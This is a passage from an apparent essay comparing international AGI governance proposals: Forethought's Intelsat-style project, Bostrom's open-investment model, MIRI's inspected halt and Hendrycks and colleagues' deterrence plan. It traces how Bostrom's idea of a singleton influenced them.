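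Forethought's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that several governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* favours this model because it shows that countries can build a strategically important technology together, and that the United States can gain more from such a project than from acting alone. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also from Forethought, gives a more detailed design in which voting power would depend on investment, as it did in Intelsat.

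Intelsat also shows where weighted voting could go wrong. The United States held about 61% of Intelsat at the start. Forethought wants several governments in charge so that if one turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it, but they could hardly do so if that government had most of the votes. Important decisions would therefore need the consent of other members too, and even that might not be enough if all the data centres were on American soil. Control of advanced AI, unlike a share in a telephone satellite, might also let one member disarm the others.

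### Shares in the company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to spread control of AGI without a new international organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere would buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already a rough version of this. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and is not very confident that it is the best one.

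In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company has official support and buys up its competitors. Foreign governments can own shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The American government regulates the company and can block a dangerous product, but promises not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. To make that promise credible, the company puts some of its data centres in other countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its word. Bostrom also imagines a hardware lock that would let, say, any four of seven governments together switch off the most important chips.

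Bostrom expects wide ownership to make the race a little less intense. A Chinese investor with a stake in the leading company would gain from its success and have some say in its decisions. He concedes that this would not persuade China to give up its own projects today, but a purely American government project would give China even more reason to compete.

He also argues that open investment is fairer than it looks. A national project owned only by Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to close to 1 when one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in the project, its worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with Bostrom's estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

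This comparison is more informative about money than about control. Bostrom's illustrative example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and founders' shares with a thousand. If founders' shares made up 1% of the total, their owners would have 91% of the votes. Most of the world could then be collecting dividends from a company that a few founders controlled.

Forethought's note on world government raises the deeper objection that nobody designed company law to govern political power. After an intelligence explosion, a chief executive might outwit the board or just ignore it. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, but only because its government could see what was happening and seize the company by force. Bostrom's model deliberately makes such a seizure difficult, so the protection that reassures foreign shareholders would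 also weaken the main check on the company.

Bostrom answers that property law has a long track record, while a new world body would have to be improvised at the worst possible moment. Officials could also work inside the company, and in a fast takeoff they would have to, because ordinary regulation would be far too slow. He means the model to last only until superintelligence arrives, but if Forethought is right, whoever is in charge then will decide what comes next.

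Bostrom does not choose between one company and several. Several companies would limit the power of each, but if one held back a harmful product, another could sell it. This is the choice between a singleton and competition that he described twenty years earlier.

### A halt with inspectors

In November 2025 MIRI's researchers turned its call for a halt into a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check that everyone complied, rather than leaving each company or country to observe a pause by itself.

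Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They point out that armies want the very abilities that would trigger the moratorium, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

Yet their own plan for keeping chips away from terrorists includes much of the equipment that inspectors would need. Sellers would register every advanced chip and report every resale. A chip could work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known places, and could switch itself off in the wrong country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new permit. Sealed cameras could confirm that the chips in a data centre were still there. Inspectors could enforce a halt with the same tools, though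 a government is more likely than a smuggler to defeat them.

Restricting chips is the easier part of a halt. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, so a lasting halt also has to restrict research on algorithms. That means monitoring what scientists work on and publish, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

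A halt also needs a way to deal with a country that refuses. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such an attack is also near the top of the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so the two plans are closer than they look. A treaty would complement the threat of sabotage by defining in advance which training runs are forbidden, so states would have less need to guess, and the threat would give members a reason to comply.

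A treaty backed by the threat of mutual sabotage might even enforce a halt without a singleton. If the United States and China could each wreck the other's AI projects, they would not need an authority above them. But this would work only while both stayed vulnerable, because a secret breakthrough that protected one side would end both the treaty and the standoff.

### What came from Bostrom

Few of these proposals use the word "singleton", and most of them have an older model as well:

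| Proposal | Terms for sole control | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders' emails | "AGI dictatorship" | Political dictatorship |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | "Strategic monopoly" | Nuclear deterrence |
| Aschenbrenner | Decisive military advantage | The Manhattan Project |
| Forethought's international project | "Decisive strategic advantage", "world government" | Intelsat |
| Bostrom's open investment | "Extreme concentrations of power" | Company and property law |
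| MIRI's halt | None needed | Nuclear inspections |

Forethought's international project owes the most to Bostrom. It uses his term for a decisive lead and his account of how such a lead could produce a single authority, which it calls a world government. Finnveden, who co-wrote the report on coups, had also worked on lock-in, where the idea of an AI singleton is central.

The link to OpenAI is plausible but less direct. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog the next year, shortly before the two discussed starting a laboratory. Both had therefore encountered Bostrom's argument that the first project to build superintelligence might take control of the world. But they could have worried that a business partner wanted too much power even if they had never read Bostrom.

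Hendrycks and colleagues cite nothing by Bostrom, although they take a remark by Geoffrey Hinton from the *New Yorker*'s profile of Bostrom. Nearly all of their plan comes from Cold War history. The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single authority, and American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, decades before Bostrom wrote about singletons. But the fear that a lead could become permanent doesn't come from the nuclear precedents, since the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years. Strategists who expect the first superintelligence to end the competition for good are relying on an argument about AI that Bostrom did more than anyone to develop.
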